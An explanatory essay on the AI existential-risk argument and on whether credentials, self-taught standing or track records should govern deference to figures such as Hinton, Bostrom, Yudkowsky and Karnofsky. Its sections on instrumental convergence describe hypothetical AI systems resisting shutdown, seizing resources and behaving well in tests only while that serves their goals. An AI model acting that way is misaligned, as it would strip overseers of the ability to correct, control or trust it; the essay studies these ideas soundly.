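# Academic credentials and self-taught voices in warnings about AI catastrophe

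## The shared argument and the people who make it

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Some of the people who have argued that this risk is serious hold chairs in computer science, some are academic philosophers, and some have no degree and built their following on blogs and internet forums. For about two decades, supporters and critics have disagreed over how much these differences in credentials should count in deciding whom to believe.

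The warning is much the same whoever gives it. Geoffrey Hinton, a machine-learning researcher and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In his *Banquet speech* (2024), he spoke of an existential threat from digital beings more intelligent than people and said, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford University when he wrote *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would turn on humanity once it expected to calculate more digits by destroying people than by cooperating with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares write that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with techniques like today's,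 "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, quotes the passage.

Their confidence differs a great deal. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Yudkowsky told the New York Times reporter that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. Bostrom gives no figure with his argument about pi. Two people can therefore accept all of the shared reasoning and still disagree widely about how worried to be.

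### The argument in four steps

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability.
2. High ability is compatible with almost any goal.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
4. So a very capable system with the wrong goals could be disastrous.

The oldest route to step 1 comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from his 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly surpass human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky gave the condition for it in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. If an improvement of size δ lets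 the system find a further improvement of size kδ, the gains cascade when k stays above 1 for long enough and fizzle when k is below 1. With a constant k below 1, the total gain approaches δ/(1 − k), which is only twice the first gain when k = 0.5. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody has a graph of progress towards the threshold at which an AI can improve itself strongly.

Step 1 could also happen without an explosion, if ordinary research led more slowly to machines that surpass people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made roughly this argument to a United States Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he doubted that more data and computing power would be enough on their own and listed conceptual breakthroughs he thought were still missing. He advised the senators to prepare anyway, because nobody could predict when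 researchers would make those breakthroughs.

Bostrom named step 2 the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and by a final goal he means something an agent pursues for its own sake. He answers the obvious objection, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it, by arguing that a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths, even if such truths exist and move every fully rational agent. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but even if he is, he could still plan flawlessly.

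This seems a good reply to the objection, but it establishes less than some readers think. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will get when they train a system. Someone who thinks that training on human writing tends to produce fairly decent machines can accept it without alarm. Bostrom did add that a pi-calculating superintelligence would probably be technically easier to build than one with human values, but that is an engineering claim, and he made it a decade before today's language models.

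Step 3, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for many different goals. A system with a goal for the future is more likely to achieve it if the system is still running then, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. Bostrom, who credits the underlying idea to earlier papers by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, lists four more such means: keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a machine with the modest task of making 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so sacrificed nothing it valued. Bostrom also notes that expansion may not be worthwhile where resources are hard to obtain or where rivals of similar strength already hold them. Hinton makes the same argument with fewer qualifications. According to Digital Watch's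 *Are we creating alien beings?*, he told an interviewer that AI systems will develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves.

In step 4, a goal can be "wrong" merely because it is incomplete. Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them (k < n), will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. For example, if a machine is told to maximise a factory's output and its objective leaves out the river, no amount of pollution will count against a slight increase in output. Bostrom adds that good behaviour in tests is weak reassurance, since a system may cooperate only while cooperation serves its goal.

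The speakers disagree over the word "could" in step 4. Yudkowsky says "will", which requires the further claims that the goals will in fact be wrong, that developers will fail to notice or correct them, and that the system will be able to defeat anyone who tries to stop it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic about AI, rejected Hinton's version in 2026. He wrote that builders of language models are making "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings, and that "Hinton should know better." Lichtenberg treats this as a dispute about whether AI is a new kind of being and concludes that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about that. This conclusion seems too quick, because none of the four steps mentions experience or consciousness, and Russell had told the senators that the problem was competence, as it is for a chess player who loses to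 a stronger program. Marcus's objection has more force against step 3, which applies only to systems that pursue goals, since it is unclear whether a model that merely imitates text has any. Russell thought that a model trained to imitate human writers may acquire goals like theirs, and that nobody has a way to find out which ones. This part of the disagreement is therefore about how language models work, and experiments can at least partly test it.

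### The competence each step needs

| Step | What someone has to judge | Relevant competence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems may exceed human ability | Whether known methods can get there, and how soon | Machine learning, forecasting |
| 2. Ability is compatible with almost any goal | Whether intelligence brings good values with it; which values training produces | Philosophy for the former, machine learning for the latter |
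| 3. Most goals favour resources and survival | What an agent with goals has reason to do; whether real systems behave that way | Philosophy and decision theory, then machine learning |
| 4. Wrong goals could be disastrous | Whether a system could get past human defences; whether firms and governments would act in time | Security, politics, forecasting |

No single degree covers everything in this table. A doctorate in machine learning prepares someone well to judge what a training method can do, but it includes no instruction on whether moral beliefs motivate by themselves, and the philosophical half of step 2 depends on that question. A philosopher may have studied that question but isn't trained to judge training methods. Neither has any special knowledge of how an intruder moves through a computer network, or of what a government does when a rival refuses to stop. Russell acknowledged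 this when he told the senators that keeping control of AI raises questions that are "not purely technological".

Hinton's warnings fall across several rows. In his banquet speech, he said that companies driven by short-term profit will not put safety first, which is a claim about economics and politics. His suggested remedy draws on an analogy with motherhood. Fortune (2025) reports his proposal that developers give AI a "maternal instinct", because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. His Nobel Prize for work on neural networks is strong evidence that he understands them, but much weaker evidence for his claims about how companies behave or for the analogy with mothers.

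In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether AI will destroy humanity is also a hybridized question. It is harder than the extinction question, which geologists can study by examining rocks, because much of the evidence on AI lies in the future.

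For a long time the subject also had hardly any literature of its own for anyone to be an expert in. In his chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume, Yudkowsky (2008) remarked that as of January 2006 he could find no major works on the topic to cite. One can discount this a little, since the neighbouring fields in the table had large literatures, but no university then offered a degree in the subject for him to take.

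### The speakers and their standing

A credential is a formal mark of competence awarded by an institution, such as a degree, a professorship or a scientific prize. An institutional affiliation is a person's tie to a university, laboratory or institute, and it may give them standing regardless of their degrees. The two are easy to confuse because they often go together.

Hinton is University Professor Emeritus of computer science at Toronto (Kalvapalle, 2024), though the label fits him only loosely. He has described himself as "a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science" who won a prize in physics. Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley with more than 40 years in AI research, and he wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists his affiliation as the Future of Humanity Institute, in Oxford's Faculty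 of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School. That affiliation ended in 2024.

Yudkowsky has no degree. He left school after eighth grade because of chronic illness and taught himself computer science. TIME describes him as a decision theorist and one of the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their creators want. He is affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to create in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, the blog at the centre of the rationalist community, an online and Bay Area movement that aims to improve reasoning and has long been concerned with AI risk. One of that community's best-known writers is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten under the pen name Scott Alexander. He trained in medicine and is also self-taught on AI.

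These people have also read and used one another's work, which makes them harder to compare. Bostrom's 2012 paper quotes Yudkowsky at length on why an alien mind would not share human desires. Russell and Norvig discuss Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in their textbook. Bostrom popularized the best-known illustration of step 3, a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips, and Yudkowsky maintains that it rests on a misunderstanding of one of his own ideas. A reader who trusts the argument because it comes from Oxford or Berkeley may be trusting, in part, the work of Yudkowsky, who left school at the end of eighth grade. Because these people have drawn on one another's work, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

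### Whether standing matters, and whether it should

Surveys, experiments and the habits of journalists can help to settle whether a speaker's standing changes what people believe, but whether it should is a matter of reasoning. Audiences might misjudge in either direction, giving a Nobel laureate too much weight on the politics of AI, or a self-taught writer too little on a philosophical point that he has studied for twenty years.

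Deference means adopting a belief, or moving towards it, because someone we consider more competent holds it. A person who accepts Hinton's view of neural networks because of who he is defers to him, but a person who works through Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and finds it sound is not deferring to Bostrom.

A person's track record, meaning their past predictions or results checked against what happened, can differ sharply from what their credentials would suggest. Russell reminded the senators that on 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report the next morning and soon afterwards conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Russell chose this single case to make a point, and it doesn't support trusting untrained forecasters, since Szilard was also a physicist. But it suggests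 that mastering a field is different from being good at predicting its future.

Epistemic trespassing occurs when an expert in one field passes judgment in another without the competence to do so. Ballantyne defines expertise by a person's evidence and skills rather than by the credentials and social markers that let someone speak with authority. By this definition, someone can be an expert without a degree, and even a laureate can trespass when judging another field. The term fits Hinton on corporate incentives better than it fits Yudkowsky, who has no formal credentials in a field of his own.

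Both questions come up in the interview with Horgan. His introduction says Yudkowsky's essays "exude the arrogance of the autodidact", though he counted this as part of their charm. Yudkowsky's lack of schooling clearly affected Horgan's impression of the essays. Horgan then asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity, a common name for the intelligence explosion, an escapist and pseudoscientific fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". This is hard to fault as a point about evidence, because the value of k does not depend on who hopes for or fears an explosion. But very few readers can estimate k, and the rest still have to decide how much to trust the people who offer an estimate.

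## Argument or authority: Yudkowsky's 2007 essay and the dispute over deferring to him

Yudkowsky had published a general answer to that problem in 2007. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a short essay on probability, argues that someone who fully understands the case for a claim learns very little more from the standing of the person making it. The essay gave the rationalist community one of its norms, and posts and comments linking to it date from December 2007 to April 2026. By 2022, though, some people close to that community thought its members were deferring too much to Yudkowsky himself.

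### The essay

Yudkowsky starts with two pairs of speakers. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record. Each makes a surprising claim about rocks and gives no argument for it. A listener named Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. In the second pair, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's explanation involves several leaps of faith. Ernie says it is the best explanation he could give to anyone. Arthur thinks David's claim is 90% likely to be true and Ernie's 10%.

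The difference between the two pairs appears when Arthur gets the missing information. If Barry and Charles then give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, Barry keeps at most a minor advantage. If David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, David's advantage stays as large as it was, whether both men are physicists or both are clowns. This assumes that Arthur knows enough to follow the arguments, which Yudkowsky writes are otherwise "just impressive noises".

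He explains the difference with a sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, even after learning that it is night, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. Knowing that the sprinkler is on "screens off" knowing that it is night, meaning that the time of day adds no information about the sidewalk once the state of the sprinkler is known.

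Yudkowsky then draws a similar chain for experts:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts tend to notice those arguments and change their minds ("In theory!", he adds). A listener who knows only what the expert believes can reason backwards, first to the probable existence of a good argument and from there to the probable truth of the claim. A listener who already knows how good the argument is has no use for the expert:

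P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

People often quote only the essay's title, but Yudkowsky ends by conceding that "you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority". A good authority, he argues, is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging the strength of a step may take intuitions that a listener can't acquire without the authority's thirty years of experience. He therefore thinks it legitimate to trust E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent decades on Bayesian probability, slightly more than himself when both make the same statement about it. But he had also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, which he could show with algebra despite Jaynes's greater authority.

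*Hug the Query*, a companion essay, compares the Wright brothers, who were bicycle mechanics, with Lord Kelvin, a far greater authority on physics. It argues that Kelvin's authority matters much less to someone who can follow the brothers' calculations, and not at all to someone who watches the plane fly. Yudkowsky admits that people often lack the background or time to check the calculations and then have to judge the speaker. The essay's advice is hard to apply to an extinction warning, since nobody can wait to see whether it comes true.

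### A worked example

How much a speaker's standing should count depends on how well the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one. Some invented numbers show how much the answer changes with that ability.

Take a claim that a listener thinks 50% likely at the start. A sound case for it exists with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. ("Sound" here means that the case holds up on the evidence it uses, so a sound case can still favour a false claim.) An expert endorses the claim with probability 0.9 if the case is sound and 0.3 if it is not. As in Yudkowsky's diagram, the expert responds only to the quality of the case. If q is the listener's probability that the case is sound, then:

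P(claim) = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

A listener who can tell for certain that the case is sound has q = 1 and reaches 80%. The expert's opinion can't change this figure, which is Yudkowsky's result.

Now suppose the listener judges soundness correctly only 70% of the time, and finds the case sound. The odds that it really is sound go from 1:1 to 7:3, so q = 0.7 and the claim's probability reaches 62%. If the expert endorses it, those odds triple (0.9/0.3) to 7:1, and the probability rises to 72.5%. If the expert does not, the odds shrink by a factor of seven (0.1/0.7) to 1:3, and the probability drops to 35%.

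| Listener's accuracy | Listener finds the case sound | Expert then endorses | Expert does not endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 27.5% |
| 70% | 62% | 72.5% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | about 79% | about 64% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the expert won't endorse the case, the 70% listener should end up below the starting point of 50%, despite having found the case sound. With these numbers, listeners need to be more than 87.5% accurate before their own verdict outweighs an expert's refusal. Even at 95% accuracy, the refusal lowers the listener's confidence by about 13 points. An expert who endorses almost everything, or who only repeats another expert, would move the listener much less. But the expert's view is perfectly screened off only in the last row.

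Listeners are also poor judges of whether they know enough to evaluate an argument. In 2024 a commenter on the essay observed that popular cranks do well in debates partly because their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments. A single flaw can invalidate an argument, and someone who checks only part of it may miss that flaw.

The row that applies to the argument about AI probably changes from step to step. A patient reader with no training in philosophy can assess much of Bostrom's claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, because he sets out his reasoning in full and it needs little outside evidence. The same reader is probably near the top row on whether an AI's improvements to itself would build on each other or peter out.

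### What experts leave out

The economist Robin Hanson raised a difficulty with the last row too, in the first comment under the essay. He wrote that people rarely give full technical cases to audiences able to understand them, and that the arguments people do present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky's remark about thirty years of experience implies that some of the rest may be hard to put into words.

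This breaks the chain, since the expert's belief now provides information about the truth that the stated argument doesn't contain. In the example, the expert might still endorse 90% of sound cases overall, but know enough besides the argument to endorse 95% of them when the claim is true and only 70% when it is false. A listener who is certain that the case is sound would then move from 80% confidence in the claim to about 84% if the expert endorses it, and to 40% if the expert does not. Yudkowsky's concession that authority deserves "slightly" more credence fits the first shift but not the second, where an informed person has seen a good argument and remains unpersuaded.

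Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's point was "surely true" and agreed that it is a mistake to believe a non-expert's plausible words over mathematics one can't understand. But he thought that people by default give authority too much weight when they can partly evaluate the arguments, and that experts themselves follow the herd and miss errors. Hanson wasn't sure there was an overall bias in either direction. Reasoning about causal diagrams can't settle this disagreement because it is about how people behave, and neither of them offered data.

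In the same thread, Yudkowsky made global warming an exception to his advice. He wrote that so many different observations bear on it that people who try to check the evidence for themselves will do even worse than people who try to choose an authority. The case for AI existential risk seems no safer for amateurs to assess, since it draws on machine learning, philosophy, security and politics. But it is harder to defer to experts on AI, because experts on global warming largely agree about its cause, while AI experts such as Hinton and Marcus disagree about the risk.

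### People who can be argued into anything

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in January 2013, begins with a friend's complaint that people lack the basic skill of believing a valid argument. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided it would be a terrible skill for most people to have.

His main evidence is his own experience, which he describes in the version he reposted on Slate Star Codex, his earlier blog. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so obviously correct that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories contradicted one another but seemed almost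 equally well proven. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and chose to believe the professors of archaeology.

He adds that a Bayesian should do this, because if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, convincingness is no evidence either way. The first row of the table shows this case, in which a listener who finds the argument sound stays at 50% and only the expert's opinion changes that estimate. Alexander and Yudkowsky therefore agree about probability but describe listeners at opposite ends of the same scale, and Alexander thinks almost everyone is near the bottom on almost every subject.

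He applies the policy to himself only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he sees a drawback in it. He writes that people who never learn this kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He doesn't discuss AI risk in the essay, but a reader could easily apply the policy there, because the argument is strange, clever people have spent years refining it, and the listener usually can't say where it fails.

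This seems a reasonable defence against being talked into certainty, but it doesn't show whether the risk is real. Alexander could defer to archaeologists because thousands of people had spent their careers on the evidence. When he first published the essay, nobody had done comparable work on AI existential risk, so "believe the professors" would mostly have meant adopting the view of people who hadn't looked into it.

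### Modesty, and Yudkowsky's reply

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) turned what Alexander had recommended for special cases into a general policy. Lewis argues that in most cases you should pay "scarcely any attention" to the view you find most persuasive and instead adopt an idealised consensus of experts. He thought this advice was especially needed among rationalists and in effective altruism, an overlapping movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

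Yudkowsky argued against modesty of this kind in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he asks, "When should I think that I may be able to do something unusually well?" He answers that it depends on how the field works. Anyone who spots a wrong price in a stock market can make money by correcting it, so an amateur should not expect to find many such errors. In other institutions nobody gains by fixing a mistake, and the official view there deserves less trust. In the closing chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he warns that a system can be failing without giving any particular outsider a way to do better. He calls both modesty and immodesty "bad heuristics" because even when they correct a real problem, people are liable to overcorrect.

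This argument is about the 0.9 and the 0.3 in the worked example. If professors gain nothing by examining an argument about extinction, and may look foolish if they endorse it, they will be about as silent on a sound case as on an unsound one, and a listener can learn almost nothing from their silence. That is plausible for 2006, when Yudkowsky could find no major works on the subject to cite. It is a much weaker reason to disregard professors who have since studied the extinction argument and rejected it.

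Someone still has to decide which fields are working badly, and the person deciding is often the one who disagrees with the experts. A commenter under Lewis's post made this objection, finding it implausible that so many fields worked as badly as rationalists supposed. The commenter also thought the book's successes were weak. One was a criticism of the Bank of Japan that Yudkowsky had taken from a recognised authority, and another was a medical treatment tried on one person. The commenter wrote that the best evidence would be a clear track record, but that the rationalist community had "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". Yudkowsky had invited this kind of scrutiny in *Hero Licensing* (2017), a dialogue he published as a supplement to the book, by offering his AI work and his fiction as case studies in when to be modest.

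### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post known as "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought the post was frightening people who had adopted Yudkowsky's estimate without examining the reasons for it. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that nobody should defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject.

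The post gives six examples. Garfinkel considers the first two fairly clear-cut:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought that it would lead to human extinction by default. Garfinkel believes that this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first planned to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived.
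- In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently believed that his small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was also designing a programming language called Flare for the purpose, and its documentation promised to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

Garfinkel calls the next three examples disputable. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement whose insights would let it use little computing power to build an AI that could rewrite itself and then rapidly transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated content. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's view has fitted AI progress since then rather better, though he notes that Hanson had also praised a project that became a dead end. The other two examples concern how strong Yudkowsky thought his arguments were. By the early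 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks still had important gaps. In 2016 he gave a central place to "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. Later critics argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about how real AI systems will behave.

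The sixth example is that, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had not publicly taken these mistakes into account. He had disowned his writing from before 2003, but Garfinkel remembered Yudkowsky's explanations as mostly about why it took him so long to become worried about AI.

These examples vary in value. Anyone can confirm that the first two predictions failed by their stated dates, but Yudkowsky made both in his late teens or early twenties and called the second only a guess. The next three examples are more recent, but readers can't count them as errors without first taking a side on AI. Garfinkel makes the same point about the early arguments and tells readers who find his criticisms unfair to disregard that example. To that extent, readers can't rely on a track record instead of judging the arguments.

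Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky, and gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something. He estimated the risk this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he described as still extremely high.

### The replies, and what Garfinkel gave up

One critic objected to how Garfinkel had selected his examples. The critic disliked the neutral title on a post that listed only negative examples, and compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, the sort of thing one could find about anybody. The objection has some merit, because Garfinkel hadn't examined other forecasters in the same way, and without a comparison it is hard to say whether six bad examples in more than twenty years is a poor record. Garfinkel answered that old predictions are the ones that have had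 time to prove clearly true or false. He also rejected the comparison with a school essay, because few 20-year-olds conclude that a technology will kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection in the comments. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought a mixed record was "the price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground. He said cautious people look better mainly because they make few large claims. He thought deference was most useful for choosing which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been very good at finding such ideas. Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker may not be unusually reliable at estimating probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

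The commenters then argued over how much this overconfidence matters. One of them, guessing that Yudkowsky put the risk at 99.99%, pointed out that work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases would then keep only one ten-thousandth of its value, because it helps only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. With a risk below 50%, the same work keeps more than half of its value. Ngo suggested correcting for the overconfidence before deferring. Suppose a project is worthwhile only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, to which he gives 90% and everyone else gives 10%. If you halve his figure to 45% and give him 30% of the weight, the result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. That is twice the 10% you would reach by ignoring him, and Ngo thought that a factor of two rarely decides a grant in such an uncertain field.

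The same correction would reduce the ten-thousandfold loss to about a factor of two, so the two sides were closer than they sounded. Their remaining disagreement was over whether people who defer to Yudkowsky make the correction. Garfinkel was most worried about newcomers, who are probably the least likely to make it.

Garfinkel later conceded a good deal. He wrote that it would be fair to regard his central thesis as "importantly under-supported", because he had set Yudkowsky's bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience without working out how to weigh them. He admitted that he had used the first examples that came to mind, after reading old documents for another purpose, and that they were very plausibly a biased sample. If he rewrote the post, he would either defend the thesis properly or present the post as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates are. He would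 also add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or remove it. He narrowed his claim about sudden progress in AI to say that high confidence in it was unreasonable in the 2000s, whether or not it turns out to happen.

Garfinkel still held that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that being early doesn't show someone is reliable, since one way to be first with an idea is to believe it before the evidence justifies it. This seems right, and the complaints about selection weaken it less than they weaken the original thesis. It gives readers grounds to discount Yudkowsky's 99.5% figure, but it isn't evidence against the four-step argument, which Garfinkel thought people should read and take seriously.

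Outsiders had long judged the rationalist community by its founder, Yudkowsky. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, Alexander answered a critic who had accused rationalists of "crackpot tendencies", largely because of Yudkowsky's beliefs. It is stranger that rationalists and their allies needed this debate among themselves, fifteen years after Yudkowsky had told them that arguments screen off authority. Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has often warned against it. Yet Garfinkel also thought that "Death with Dignity" contained few substantial arguments. The post caused a great stir, and he couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect under another name.

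Readers who were moved by it did not, strictly speaking, break the rule in the 2007 essay, which lets a listener with no argument to examine infer something from what an expert believes. They did have to decide whether Yudkowsky was an expert, but his lack of a degree played almost no part in how the two sides answered that question. Garfinkel mentioned it once, in a footnote saying that some people dismiss Yudkowsky too readily because of it. The two sides argued over his past predictions, his originality and his years of work on the problem, using these to judge his expertise as people elsewhere use credentials.

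## The Singularity Institute and the donors who asked for endorsements

Donors who fund research have to trust the researchers as well as check their arguments, because most of the work they are paying for doesn't exist yet. The Singularity Institute, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013, asked for that trust with very little academic standing. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the institute in 2011 and 2012 and advised against donating to it. He later led the funder Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants to MIRI of $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.

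In a June 2010 blog post, GiveWell called the risks and upsides of AI "enormous" and regretted that many people laughed off the subject, but said the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell 2010).

### Whom the institute named

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. It was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. According to Karnofsky's notes, he told the staff that his own doubts about their work didn't matter much because he knew so little about AI research, so he had looked at how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed for the same reasons he did. Many impressive people spoke at its conference, the Singularity Summit, but few explicitly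 endorsed the institute's mission and its ability to carry it out.

The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They said Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal to their ideas, found nobody, and become a donor.

Karnofsky also wanted achievements, such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions. The institute's existing publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. He thought people with rare insight into AI should be able to make something that outsiders would recognise as impressive, perhaps in speech recognition or translation, though he didn't think the mission required it. The staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals and gain more prestigious affiliations. They were less sure about commercial work, which might help someone else to build a dangerous AI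 first. They said their record was thin partly because they kept changing direction. The programming language Flare, for example, could have been impressive, but Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky said he understood, but as an outsider he would wait for the achievements.

### What Tallinn could vouch for

Karnofsky phoned Tallinn on 10 May 2011. According to the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn said his knowledge of the institute's research was limited. He credited the institute mainly with pointing out the problem, which he had first heard about from its staff. Karnofsky said he was "struggling for a way to evaluate" the team and saw few technical credentials. Tallinn replied that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems.

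Tallinn's opinion deserves some weight because he was an experienced programmer giving his own money. But Karnofsky needed to know whether the team could produce useful research, and Tallinn had seen too little of its output to judge.

The emails that followed also cast some doubt on the search for rebuttals. Karnofsky described an AI that becomes extremely good at predicting the results of possible actions, without rewriting its own code, and merely reports its predictions. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered". By the next day he had answered that such a system would be inherently unstable, because someone could connect it to a simple program that keeps asking for the best action and then carries it out. This reply, which he refined in later emails, is reasonable, but several days of looking for objections had apparently not turned up Karnofsky's fairly simple one.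 Tallinn, whose endorsement Karnofsky was checking, also hoped to put Karnofsky's arguments to Nick Bostrom.

Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was on the call and was more doubtful. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the idea of "friendly" AI was so vague that it might not apply to what happened, and that the steps people associate with defusing this bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off.

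### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, explained why GiveWell still didn't recommend the institute. For a long time he had believed his objections could easily come from his own poor understanding. He changed his mind after many discussions with supporters and with non-supporters whom he considered well informed. He had three main objections to the institute's case for "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals reasonably in harmony with what humans want:

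- An extremely powerful machine set to pursue a supposedly friendly goal would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.
- The institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool displays the answer, as Google Maps does, while an agent acts on it. Karnofsky thought tools were much safer and could help people to work out how to build a safe agent.
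- The institute's scenario needed many specific things to be true, including a sudden jump to general AI. He thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

He then said he had to give heavy weight to the general competence of the organisation's people, because its mission didn't consist of repeating activities that had worked before. One of his complaints was a "lack of impressive endorsements". He reasoned that a group making claims with such enormous implications should have won more support if it argued them well. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but after watching both speak he suspected that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong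 institutions. His view would have shifted "somewhat" if they had clearly and publicly endorsed the institute's arguments.

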